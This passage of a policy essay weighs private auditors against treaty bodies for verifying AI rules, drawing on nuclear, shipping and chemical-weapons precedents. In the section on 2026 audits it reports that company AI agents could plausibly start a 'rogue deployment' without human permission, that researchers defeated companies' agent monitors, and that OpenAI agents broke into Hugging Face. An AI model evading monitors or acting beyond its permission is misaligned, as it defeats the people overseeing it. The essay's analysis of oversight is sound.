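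Secret projects are a separate problem, because inspectors cannot use a right of entry if they don't know where a site is. Governments sometimes give the IAEA intelligence about hidden sites, but they would be slower to trust a non-profit with it. A private body would have to rely more on whistleblowers, commercial satellite images and records of chip sales.

### What auditors can see in 2026

Most outside auditing of frontier models in 2026 happens at the companies' invitation. In September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document containing a voluntary pledge to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform rules to point to when they negotiate with the companies.

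The auditor with the most access is probably METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit funded by donations. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models in 2025, the private evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. A year later, METR staff were working inside the AI companies.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a month-long exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could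 not have made it very hard to stop.

None of the four companies could veto that report, but each could redact its own information or leave the exercise without the public hearing of it. METR acknowledges that it needs good relations with the companies and that this affected its choices. It avoided inviting comparisons between them and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

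Even brief access can be productive when the question is narrow. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which researchers tried to defeat the systems the companies use to monitor their own AI agents. One METR employee did the first alone, and another did the second with someone from Redwood Research, a safety non-profit. The researchers found new weaknesses in both exercises.

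Outside researchers got access to OpenAI after a large accident, but the six days they had were too short. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they got two days on site at first and six in the end. They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

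METR had much longer at Anthropic, where it studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the project took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and used about fifteen interviews and internal data on computing, headcount and test scores. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

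The public cannot see most of the basis for that estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He has a point, since an international verifier that published such a roadmap would spread the acceleration it was supposed to restrain.

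In mid-October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) went further and announced employee-like access for METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators get weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing a chapter of one Anthropic report, needs the company's approval to publish.

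METR has criticised its host, Anthropic, more than once. In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic then let METR stay. An invited auditor can evidently disagree with its host, at least if the host tolerates it.

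OpenAI has tighter arrangements with four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November. The company says it is offering access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and partly trained models, depending on what each assessment needs, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

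As Mother Jones reported, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which employees Apollo may interview. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved in advance. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. These limits may do little harm to research on how well a safety test works, but they make verification nearly impossible, because a company hiding a training run would not let a verifier interview the people working on it.

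Some caution by the companies is reasonable. An auditor that works at several laboratories collects secrets from all of them, which makes it a target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank, is trying to turn these separate deals into a common practice. Miles Brundage, who co-founded it and used to advise OpenAI on policy, writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that its aim is to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four "assurance levels" for audits. At the first, which they considered the highest reached in practice as of January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company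 tells them and mostly assess particular systems. At the second, they see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. Only at the fourth can they rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues thought that neither the third nor the fourth was feasible yet.

METR's work at Anthropic has probably reached the second level on some questions. An agreement between the United States and China would need something near the fourth, since each side would expect the other to cheat if it could. Access alone would not bring either a private body or a treaty agency to that level.

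Auditors also need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that the science did not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies rarely make safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. An auditor with full access to a company's records could tell whether it had kept to a compute limit, but might not be able to tell whether its model was safe.

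### The seismic stations of 1986

In the 1980s a private group obtained access to the Soviet Union that the American government did not have. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. American scientists would set up three seismic stations near the main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists would help set up three near the American site in Nevada. The first instruments in Kazakhstan were recording by July.

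Mikhail Gorbachev had suspended Soviet tests the year before and wanted the United States to do the same, so he had a political reason to show that monitoring was possible. The Reagan administration opposed a test ban and attached conditions to the Soviet scientists' visas, which delayed the other half of the exchange. The private body had got round American reluctance by dealing with the Soviet government, but it still depended on both governments.

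The invitation also required the Americans to switch off their instruments during Soviet nuclear tests, which resumed in February 1987. They therefore could not have caught the Soviet Union exceeding the agreed limit on the size of explosions. But they could measure how well the local rock carried shock waves, which helps seismologists elsewhere judge the size of a distant test. In September 1987 the scientists set off chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tonnes (about 0.01 to 0.02 kilotons) near the site, and the stations recorded them clearly.

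In 1988 the two governments each measured one test at the other's site, and in 1990 they agreed on verification rules that included seismic stations on each other's territory. The private project probably helped by making the idea familiar, though relations were improving anyway. The same two organisations went further in July 1989, when American physicists boarded the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea and measured the radiation from a nuclear warhead on one of its missiles. They could inspect only the launcher the Soviet navy offered them.

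The United States and China could try something similar with AI before they agree on any limits. An American university and a Chinese academy might count the chips at one data centre in each country, or test devices for monitoring the traffic between chips. That would show whether the methods work at real sites. If the hosts unplugged the devices whenever an important training run began, as the Soviet Union did with the seismometers, the project would still produce useful engineering but wouldn't verify anything.

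### Peer review among nuclear operators

American nuclear companies gave a private body regular access to their plants because they feared that an accident at any plant in the country might shut down the whole industry. This fear followed the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, and by the end of the year the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers on loan from other companies, visit each plant about every two years. They spend around two weeks watching staff work, interviewing them and reading records, and then grade the plant from 1 to 5.

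INPO keeps the grades and reports from the public so that employees can admit mistakes without publicity. But the chief executives learn how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the government's nuclear regulator to withhold INPO reports that it had received in confidence.

Safety improved a great deal. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per American reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The regulator also became stricter in those years, so not all of the improvement can be credited to INPO.

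The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how secrecy can weaken private oversight. INPO had criticised its management privately for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's private criticism had much more effect after that. It told the owner's board how bad the management was, and the company's two top executives soon left.

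The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which the industry founded in Moscow in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster, extended peer review across borders. Its members include American, Russian and Chinese operators, and a visiting team usually contains engineers from several countries. No treaty requires a plant to admit the team. But until the Fukushima accident in 2011, the reviews dealt mostly with how staff ran a plant and much less with whether its design could survive a disaster such as a tsunami. The members widened the scope of the reviews afterwards.

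AI companies have some of the same motives as nuclear operators. A disaster caused by one company's model could bring harsh rules for all of them, and many of their employees have asked for a way to slow down together. However, nuclear operators mostly sell electricity in separate regions, so they lose little by teaching one another, while OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and researchers. They probably wouldn't lend engineers to inspect each other's laboratories, so an AI version of INPO would need its own staff. It could still promise to keep its findings secret if companies were candid with its inspectors. That would help it find weak safeguards and learn from accidents, but it would do little to reassure a rival government, which would want to know what the inspectors had found.

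### Watching from outside

A private body can do some of its work without entering any sites. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which took effect in March 1999, has no permanent inspectorate. Its members can send a fact-finding mission to a state they suspect, but they have apparently never done so. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, decided in 1998 to do its own monitoring. Its Landmine Monitor published its first report in May 1999 and has reported every year since.

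Landmine Monitor's researchers collect news reports, talk to officials, survivors and mine-clearance teams, and compare what they learn with the declarations treaty members must file each year. In 2013 campaigners and journalists drew attention to evidence that Yemeni government troops had laid mines near the capital two years earlier. Yemen, a treaty member, admitted the violation that November. Stockpiles are harder to check. Governments must declare how many mines they have left to destroy, so the researchers can report a missed deadline, but they cannot search warehouses for undeclared mines.

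Epoch AI does comparable work on data centres. In November 2025 it opened a public database of the largest ones, based on satellite images, building permits and company announcements. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so Epoch's analysts look for cooling equipment on the roofs and around the buildings and use it to estimate how much power the site can use. Suppose they count 100 cooling units and each can remove a megawatt of heat. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the cooling, the site could run about 67,000 chips. The true number may be lower if the owner has installed spare cooling or not yet filled the building.

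At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, the chips there could complete a forbidden training run of 10^27 operations in about 174 days. Epoch AI could therefore warn that a site was large enough to break the limit, often months before it opened, because builders cannot hide construction on that scale. But it could not tell whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions.

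AI is harder to monitor from outside than landmines are. Landmine Monitor's researchers can interview a villager injured by a mine, but a forbidden training run may hurt nobody and leave no trace outside the building. Coverage is also incomplete. Epoch AI estimated that its first set of sites held about 15 per cent of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide. Smaller sites are harder to recognise, and fewer useful documents are public in China. An annual declaration of data centres by each government would help a great deal, as the mine treaty's declarations do, because outsiders could then look for large sites missing from the list.

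### Rules that each kind of access could check

If a company cooperated, a private body could account for how the chips it had seen were used over time and re-run samples of their work. But the company could not prove that it had no other chips, because chip makers, cloud providers and electricity companies hold that evidence. Those suppliers could also sign contracts with the private body, but a single large supplier's refusal would leave a gap, whereas a law could require all of them to report.

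| Access | Rules it could check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| From outside | Duties to publish safety plans; limits on building very large data centres; some rules on how a released model behaves | What chips compute; models kept in-house |
| Invitation | Whether promised tests took place; whether safeguards work during the visit | Whatever the host leaves out; anything after the visit |
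| Contract | Compute limits at declared sites; continuing duties to test and monitor models | Undeclared sites; companies that do not sign |
| National law | Compute limits across a country's companies; incident reporting; rules on internal use of models | Military work; laboratories abroad |
| A government's invitation to a military site | A single narrow fact, such as the number of chips in one building | Nearly everything else |

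Checking most of the safety rules in the leaders' call of September 2026, such as testing before release and independent evaluation, requires only a good contract if the company is willing, or a national law if it is not. A private body could therefore check them in Europe or the United States without a treaty. A limit on training would be harder to check because the auditors would need legal powers over the whole chip supply.

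A limit that bound both the United States and China would be harder still for a private body to verify. Both countries could pass laws admitting the same body, which would open nearly as much civilian work to inspection as a treaty would. But neither government would have promised the other to keep its law, and either could repeal it as soon as the auditors found something embarrassing. Both would probably also keep their military data centres closed. The body could then certify that companies had kept to the limit but not that either country had, because the same chips can train civilian or military models.

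## Whether findings would be believed and acted on

Inspectors given all the access they ask for still have to convince people who were not there. If auditors report that an American company kept to a training limit, the Chinese government has to decide whether to believe them, and if they report a breach, someone has to act on it. Supporters of a treaty body expect governments to take its findings more seriously than a non-profit's.

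### What a clean report is worth

As an illustration, suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a company is breaking a rule. An inspector who never raises false alarms visits and reports no violation. How much should this reassure the government? Of 1,000 companies in the same position, 200 would be cheating.

An inspector with good access, who catches 90 per cent of violations, exposes 180 of the 200 cheats and misses 20. She gives clean reports to those 20 and to the 800 honest companies, so about 2 per cent of her clean reports are wrong (20 out of 820). An inspector with poor access, who catches 40 per cent, misses 120 cheats, and about 13 per cent of his clean reports are wrong (120 out of 920).

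Now suppose there is an even chance that the company has captured the first inspector, so that she always reports a clean result. She misses 20 cheats if she is honest and all 200 if she is captured, an average of 110. A clean report from her then leaves about a 12 per cent chance of a violation (110 out of 910). Doubt about her independence cancels nearly all the benefit of her better access.

In general, if q is the chance of a violation before the visit, d the share of violations an honest inspector catches, and c the chance of capture, the chance that remains after a clean report is

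q(1 − e) / (1 − qe), where e = d(1 − c)

A second visit raises the chance of catching a violation much more when the inspector sees too little than when the inspector may be captured. The last column of the table is based on the assumptions that an honest inspector is as likely to catch a violation on the second visit as on the first, and that a captured inspector stays captured.

| Inspector | Chance of a violation after one clean report | After two |
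|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, certainly independent | 2% | 0.2% |
| Catches 40%, certainly independent | 13% | 8% |
| Catches 90%, even chance of capture | 12% | 11% |

Readers will also disagree about c, the chance that the auditor is captured. For an American non-profit, Washington might put it at 5 per cent and Beijing at 80 per cent. After the same clean report, Washington would then estimate the chance of a violation at about 3 per cent and Beijing at 17 per cent. Beijing's estimate would have hardly fallen, so even an honest auditor can be of little use to a rival government.

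Accusations have a similar problem if false alarms are possible. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the inspector secretly works for a competitor and accuses everybody, only about 70 per cent of the accusations are true. A government that wants to protect its company can then dismiss the report as a plot, and some of its allies may partly believe that claim.

### Inspectors whom the inspected pay

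For more than a century, shipping has relied on private inspectors whom the shipowner chooses and pays. Classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register and the American Bureau of Shipping, write technical rules for hulls and machinery and check whether ships meet them. Many governments also let the societies carry out the safety inspections that treaties require of ships flying their flags. About a dozen leading societies cover more than 90 per cent of the world's cargo tonnage. An owner who finds one society too strict can switch to another.

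The tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and polluted about 400 kilometres of coast. It flew Malta's flag, and RINA, an Italian classification society, had certified it. A Paris court convicted RINA in 2008 of negligence in renewing the ship's certificate, and France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012.

The system has survived such failures partly because other people check the societies' work. Port inspectors can board a visiting ship and detain it if it is unsafe, and port authorities publish how often they detain the ships each society has certified. After the *Erika* disaster, the European Union tightened its supervision of the societies, and it can now fine them or withdraw its recognition. The leading societies also agreed that when an owner switches to another society, the old one passes on the list of overdue repairs, so the owner cannot escape them.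 Similar checks would help with AI auditors, but their mistakes may stay hidden inside a company's data centre and be harder to spot than a corroded hull.

### How AI proposals would accredit and pay evaluators

AI evaluators are in a weaker position than ship surveyors. According to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, frontier companies largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the tests, who pays and what the public learns. They warn that private verifiers could be captured if legislators require them without designing them properly. They also report that Anthropic, one of the companies being inspected, has worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice.

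Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license the verifiers. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse, describes the bill's terms most fully. Large developers would undergo annual audits of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Only those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire licensed verifiers, who would judge whether the framework itself was good enough. The bill has rules on conflicts of interest, and Congress's audit office would review the verifiers' independence and capacity every year.

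Anthropic has circulated a looser draft bill. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

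| Proposal | Who approves evaluators | Who pays them | Main protection against capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department, by licence | The developer hires them | Conflict-of-interest rules; loss of licence; yearly review |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department, by registration | The developer may | Pay cannot depend on the result |
| Brundage and colleagues | An accreditation programme, with a non-profit to oversee auditors | Alternatives to payment by the developer need urgent study | Disclosure of financial ties; standard contracts; waiting periods between jobs |
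| Kalkar and colleagues | A public or standalone oversight body | A fund between companies and evaluators | The payer and the evaluator are separate |

A ban on paying for a particular result would stop the crudest corruption, but a verifier also wants to be hired again. If it earns $10 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for another four years, a harsh report puts $40 million at risk, even if the fee for that report is fixed. The FRONTIER Act would make this problem worse because so few developers would meet its spending threshold that each verifier might depend on one or two clients. The need to keep its licence gives a verifier a reason to be strict, but only if the department notices poor work.

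Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a friendly auditor, and a waiting period before staff can move between a company and its auditor. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that Congress set up in 2002 after accountants approved false accounts at the energy company Enron. The government approves that board's standards, and publicly traded companies fund it through a compulsory fee, so no company can threaten to take its business elsewhere.

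A compulsory fee could also pay for AI inspections. The 580-person inspection agency costed earlier would need about €174 million a year. If six developers split this equally, each would pay €29 million, or about 1 per cent of the yearly AI spending of the smallest developer that the FRONTIER Act's strictest rules would cover. If someone other than the companies chose the inspectors, a company could not reward a lenient one. Funding therefore looks like a private body's easiest problem to solve, at least within one country. But the companies would still have a reason to win over whoever ran the fund, and someone with legal authority would have to make them pay.

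State laws are moving in the same direction. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. They also report that California passed SB 813 in September 2026, although the legal institute LawAI had earlier counted a Californian bill of this kind as failed. Under SB 813, a state agency designates verifiers that can show expertise, independence and documented methods, but companies don't have to use them.

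### The home government

A fund can protect an inspector from a company, but not from the government of the country where the inspector is based. ICANN, the Californian corporation that manages internet domain names, was founded in 1998 and did its central job under the American government's supervision for its first 18 years. During that time, it needed the Commerce Department's approval to add a new ending such as ".com" to the internet's master list.

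In 2005 ICANN was close to approving ".xxx", a web address ending for pornographic sites, when the US Commerce Department asked it to delay after thousands of complaints from Americans. Other governments also objected, and ICANN rejected the proposal in 2007. The company behind it appealed to an independent panel, which found in 2010, by two votes to one, that ICANN had not applied its own policies neutrally. ICANN approved ".xxx" the following year. The American government had never formally vetoed anything, but nobody could be sure how much its wishes had influenced ICANN. Such doubt raises c in the clean-report example.

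The American government let its contract with ICANN expire on 1 October 2016, partly to answer foreign complaints that had grown after Edward Snowden exposed American surveillance in 2013. Four American states sued to stop this and lost. Bodies representing internet businesses, technical experts, users and governments can now act together to remove ICANN's directors or reject its budget. In 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Ukrainian government asked ICANN to withdraw Russia's ".ru" domain, and ICANN refused, saying it had to stay neutral. This is some evidence that a private American body can resist taking sides, although the American government does not seem to have pressed ICANN to grant the request.

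However, ICANN is still subject to American law and needs a licence from the US Treasury to do business with people under American sanctions. An American non-profit that verified AI rules would probably also need permission to install advanced monitoring equipment in the data centres of Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI developer, because the United States put the company on an export blacklist in January 2025. The American government could stop an inspection in China by refusing permission.

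Moving the verifier to Geneva or Singapore would reduce this dependence on Washington, but the verifier would then depend on its new host and would still need American banks, cloud services and probably chips.

### Lawsuits and immunity

A private body can also be taken to court over its findings. Americans who had won damages against Iran over terrorist attacks asked US courts to make ICANN hand over Iran's ".ir" ending. ICANN won on appeal in 2016, but for two years Iranian internet users had depended on American judges. After the *Prestige*, a tanker that the American Bureau of Shipping had certified, sank off the Spanish coast in 2002, Spain sued the Bureau for about $1 billion. The Bureau won after nine years of litigation.

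Working for a government doesn't necessarily protect a private inspector from lawsuits. After a ferry sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than a thousand people, relatives went to court in Italy against RINA, the private company that had certified the ship. RINA argued that it had acted on behalf of Panama and so shared Panama's immunity from foreign courts. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that this immunity does not apply unless the inspector was exercising public powers.

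An intergovernmental organisation usually has immunity from lawsuits by companies it accuses of cheating. A non-profit that accused a trillion-dollar company would have to be able to withstand a lawsuit even if the accusation was correct, and that prospect might make it soften its wording. Brundage and colleagues suggest laws that protect auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice. Governments can go further and grant a private body immunity. The International Committee of the Red Cross is a private association under Swiss law, but agreements with about a hundred governments give it many of the protections of an intergovernmental organisation, so it can keep what its staff see in prisons and war zones out of court.

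Immunity does not stop a powerful government from applying pressure in other ways. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the prosecutor and several judges of the International Criminal Court, a treaty body with more than 120 member states. American companies and banks had to stop serving the officials. The sanctions probably hurt the court less than they would have hurt a non-profit with its money in New York, because the court's members continued to fund it.

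### Acting without a public mandate

The public doesn't elect a non-profit's board, so a company or country that the non-profit criticises can question its right to judge. The Forest Stewardship Council, founded in 1993 after governments had failed to agree on a forest treaty, sets standards for responsible forestry. It partly answers this objection by having its members vote in three chambers, for economic, social and environmental interests. Each chamber has a third of the votes, split equally between members from richer and poorer countries. A proposal also needs a majority in every chamber, so timber companies can't take over the council by joining in large numbers.

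The council has acted against powerful companies. In 2007 it ended its association with Asia Pulp & Paper, one of the world's largest paper producers, over destructive logging. But shared voting protected the council's standards better than it protected the inspections. Forest companies choose and pay the auditors who apply the standards. Greenpeace International left the council in 2018 because it considered the standards too unevenly applied. In 2020 the campaign group Earthsight accused Ukrainian state foresters of illegally felling trees that ended up in IKEA chairs with the council's certificate.

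An AI verifier could have three chambers, one for developers, one for governments, and one for outside researchers and the public. If American and Chinese members each had half the votes in every chamber, neither side could push through a rule that suited only its own companies. But each side could also block the other, much as governments do in a treaty organisation. The members would still have to decide who counted as independent, which would be hard in the case of Chinese civil society groups that need the state's approval to exist.

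The other way for a private verifier to get a mandate is from lawmakers. Kalkar and colleagues think lawmakers should decide which systems need independent verification, and that a verifier should not choose which risks deserve government action. It would only check whether a particular system met requirements set by others. In a poll by Fathom, which campaigns for private verifiers, 56 per cent of Americans trusted independent experts to develop rules for AI, but that trust would not give a non-profit much standing in China.

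### How treaty inspectors have fared

Treaty bodies share some of these weaknesses, because the states they inspect also fund them. In 2002 the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), campaigned to remove its director-general, José Bustani. The United States accused him of mismanagement. He said it feared that his attempt to bring Iraq into the treaty would get in the way of a war. The members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful, but he did not get his job back.

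Iraq also showed that a government that has largely made up its mind may not be convinced by a treaty body's clean report. On 7 March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators eventually concluded that the programme had ended in 1991, so the inspectors were right. In the terms of the earlier example, a government that starts out 95 per cent sure of a violation will still think it about 66 per cent likely after a clean report from an honest inspector who catches nine violations in ten.

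**Iran.** *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in 2002. IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, the agency's board referred it to the Security Council in 2006, and the council imposed sanctions. This led to the 2015 deal, in which Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. A private group had exposed the sites, but Iran faced consequences only because an official body confirmed the breach and the great powers agreed to act.

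The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept to it. The IAEA couldn't make the United States honour its commitments, and Iran later began to exceed the deal's limits. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) concluded that agreements of this kind remain sensitive to changes of leadership in the countries that signed them.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach again, because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Iran then kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. Before the attacks it had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.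 The IAEA does not know how much of that uranium survived.

The IAEA's board did not report Iran's breach to the Security Council until 9 September 2026. It had put off the step three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). The board voted 23 to 3, with Russia and China against. Both can veto new sanctions, and both joined Iran in stating that the referral lacked a legal basis, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told AFP that the resolution was "an exercise in futility" (*IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026).

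Almost 15 months passed between the finding and the referral. In that time, a company with 100,000 chips running at the speed assumed in earlier examples could complete nearly four forbidden training runs of 10^27 operations each. An AI verifier that had to send every violation through a board of governments and then the Security Council would often report on models that people were already using.

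In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, written during the bombing of Iran, Brundage observed that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about the country. He likes the idea of an AI equivalent and thinks chips may be easier to monitor than nuclear material, but he warns that such an agency would not settle what to do about a country that refuses to comply. He also describes a "last mile" problem, in which inspectors can measure large-scale uranium enrichment, but the United States and Israel apparently still disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. Inspectors at an AI company might likewise count its chips correctly without noticing that it had switched off a safety feature that slowed its research. The 2015 deal was designed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, to leave time for diplomacy, but Brundage thinks some dangerous steps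 in AI could conceivably take only hours.

In 2013 Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty to avoid American air strikes after a chemical attack near Damascus. It declared 26 locations, and the OPCW later verified the destruction of all the chemicals it had declared. The inspectors suspected that the declaration was incomplete, and found that Syria had kept using chemical weapons. The treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights and other privileges in 2021, but Russia blocked stronger action in the Security Council. No member demanded a short-notice inspection, although Syria would have had no right to refuse one.

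Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities invited OPCW inspectors in. In the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the director-general reported that over 100 more locations might have been involved in the programme. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of them. Some evidence had disappeared, including 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo. By September the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of 42 bombs, the first such work since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, credited the inspectors' years of work and the new government's cooperation (Guldogan, 2026, *UN hails major breakthrough in efforts to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons legacy*).

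The inspectors had a treaty right of access for more than eleven years, but they found these weapons only after a change of government. But they did tell members year after year that they could not consider Syria's declaration accurate and complete, and the discoveries of 2026 proved them right. The IAEA used similar language about Iran in November, when it said it was "not able to conclude" that nobody had diverted nuclear material (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). A private auditor can do the same if its contract lets it announce that a company has refused access. The OPCW's staff, though, could do it without fear that Syria would sue or stop hiring them.

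Some governments did not believe the inspectors. At a Security Council meeting a few months before the bombs were found, Russia's representative accused the OPCW of fabricating evidence and relying on "mock witnesses", according to the UN's *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Most of the other members who spoke supported its work. A treaty body's reputation can evidently survive an attack by one great power, but that power can still block action on its findings. Fear of planted inspectors is also sometimes justified. American intelligence used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

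So treaty inspectors have usually been right, but their findings have rarely changed what a determined violator does when a great power protects it. A private body could perhaps be as accurate with enough access and money. The sanctions of 2006 are the best evidence that a treaty gives inspectors more influence over violators, because a non-profit cannot put a violation on the Security Council's agenda.

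### What international law adds

Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in China, makes a broader case for an intergovernmental body in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). Huang argues that non-governmental organisations can have influence but lack authority. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking for a pause on the most powerful AI systems drew more than 30,000 signatures and started a debate, but produced no regulation. A treaty could make standards binding, give poorer countries an equal vote in the full assembly, and set up procedures for disputes. Huang would like the organisation China has founded in Shanghai to work this way, with duties added through later protocols. Its published terms don't yet include monitoring.

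This argument is strongest on what happens after a violation. When a state breaks a treaty, international law allows the other members to take proportionate steps that would normally be illegal, such as suspending some of their own obligations to it. But a state that ignores a non-profit's standards breaks no legal duty unless it has accepted them in a treaty or contract. Other governments could still deny it market access under their own laws, though they would have to defend the restriction under trade rules.

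The argument is weaker on who should do the inspecting, because governments could write the duties into a treaty and accept a private body's measurements as evidence of a breach. A binding duty also doesn't ensure a response, as Iran and Syria show. Within one country, a private evaluator's finding might have quicker consequences than a treaty body's. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could take an evaluator's warning to a federal judge, who could suspend the model. But the judge could act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, which would exclude an ordinary breach of a compute limit.

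### How an accused party could appeal

The company in the earlier example declared 70 days of training, but its chips had run for 120. It says it used them for a second model on the other 50 days. Who hears that defence depends on the kind of body that accused the company.

Under a treaty like the IAEA's, the company probably couldn't appeal a finding itself. Its government would put the case to the board, where friends and rivals would vote on it. The IAEA's standard inspection agreement provides for arbitration of many disputes, but not of a board finding that the agency cannot verify that nuclear material is still in peaceful use. The agency's immunity would also make it hard for the company to sue. This arrangement favors governments with allies on the board and leaves a company with little recourse if its government won't defend it.

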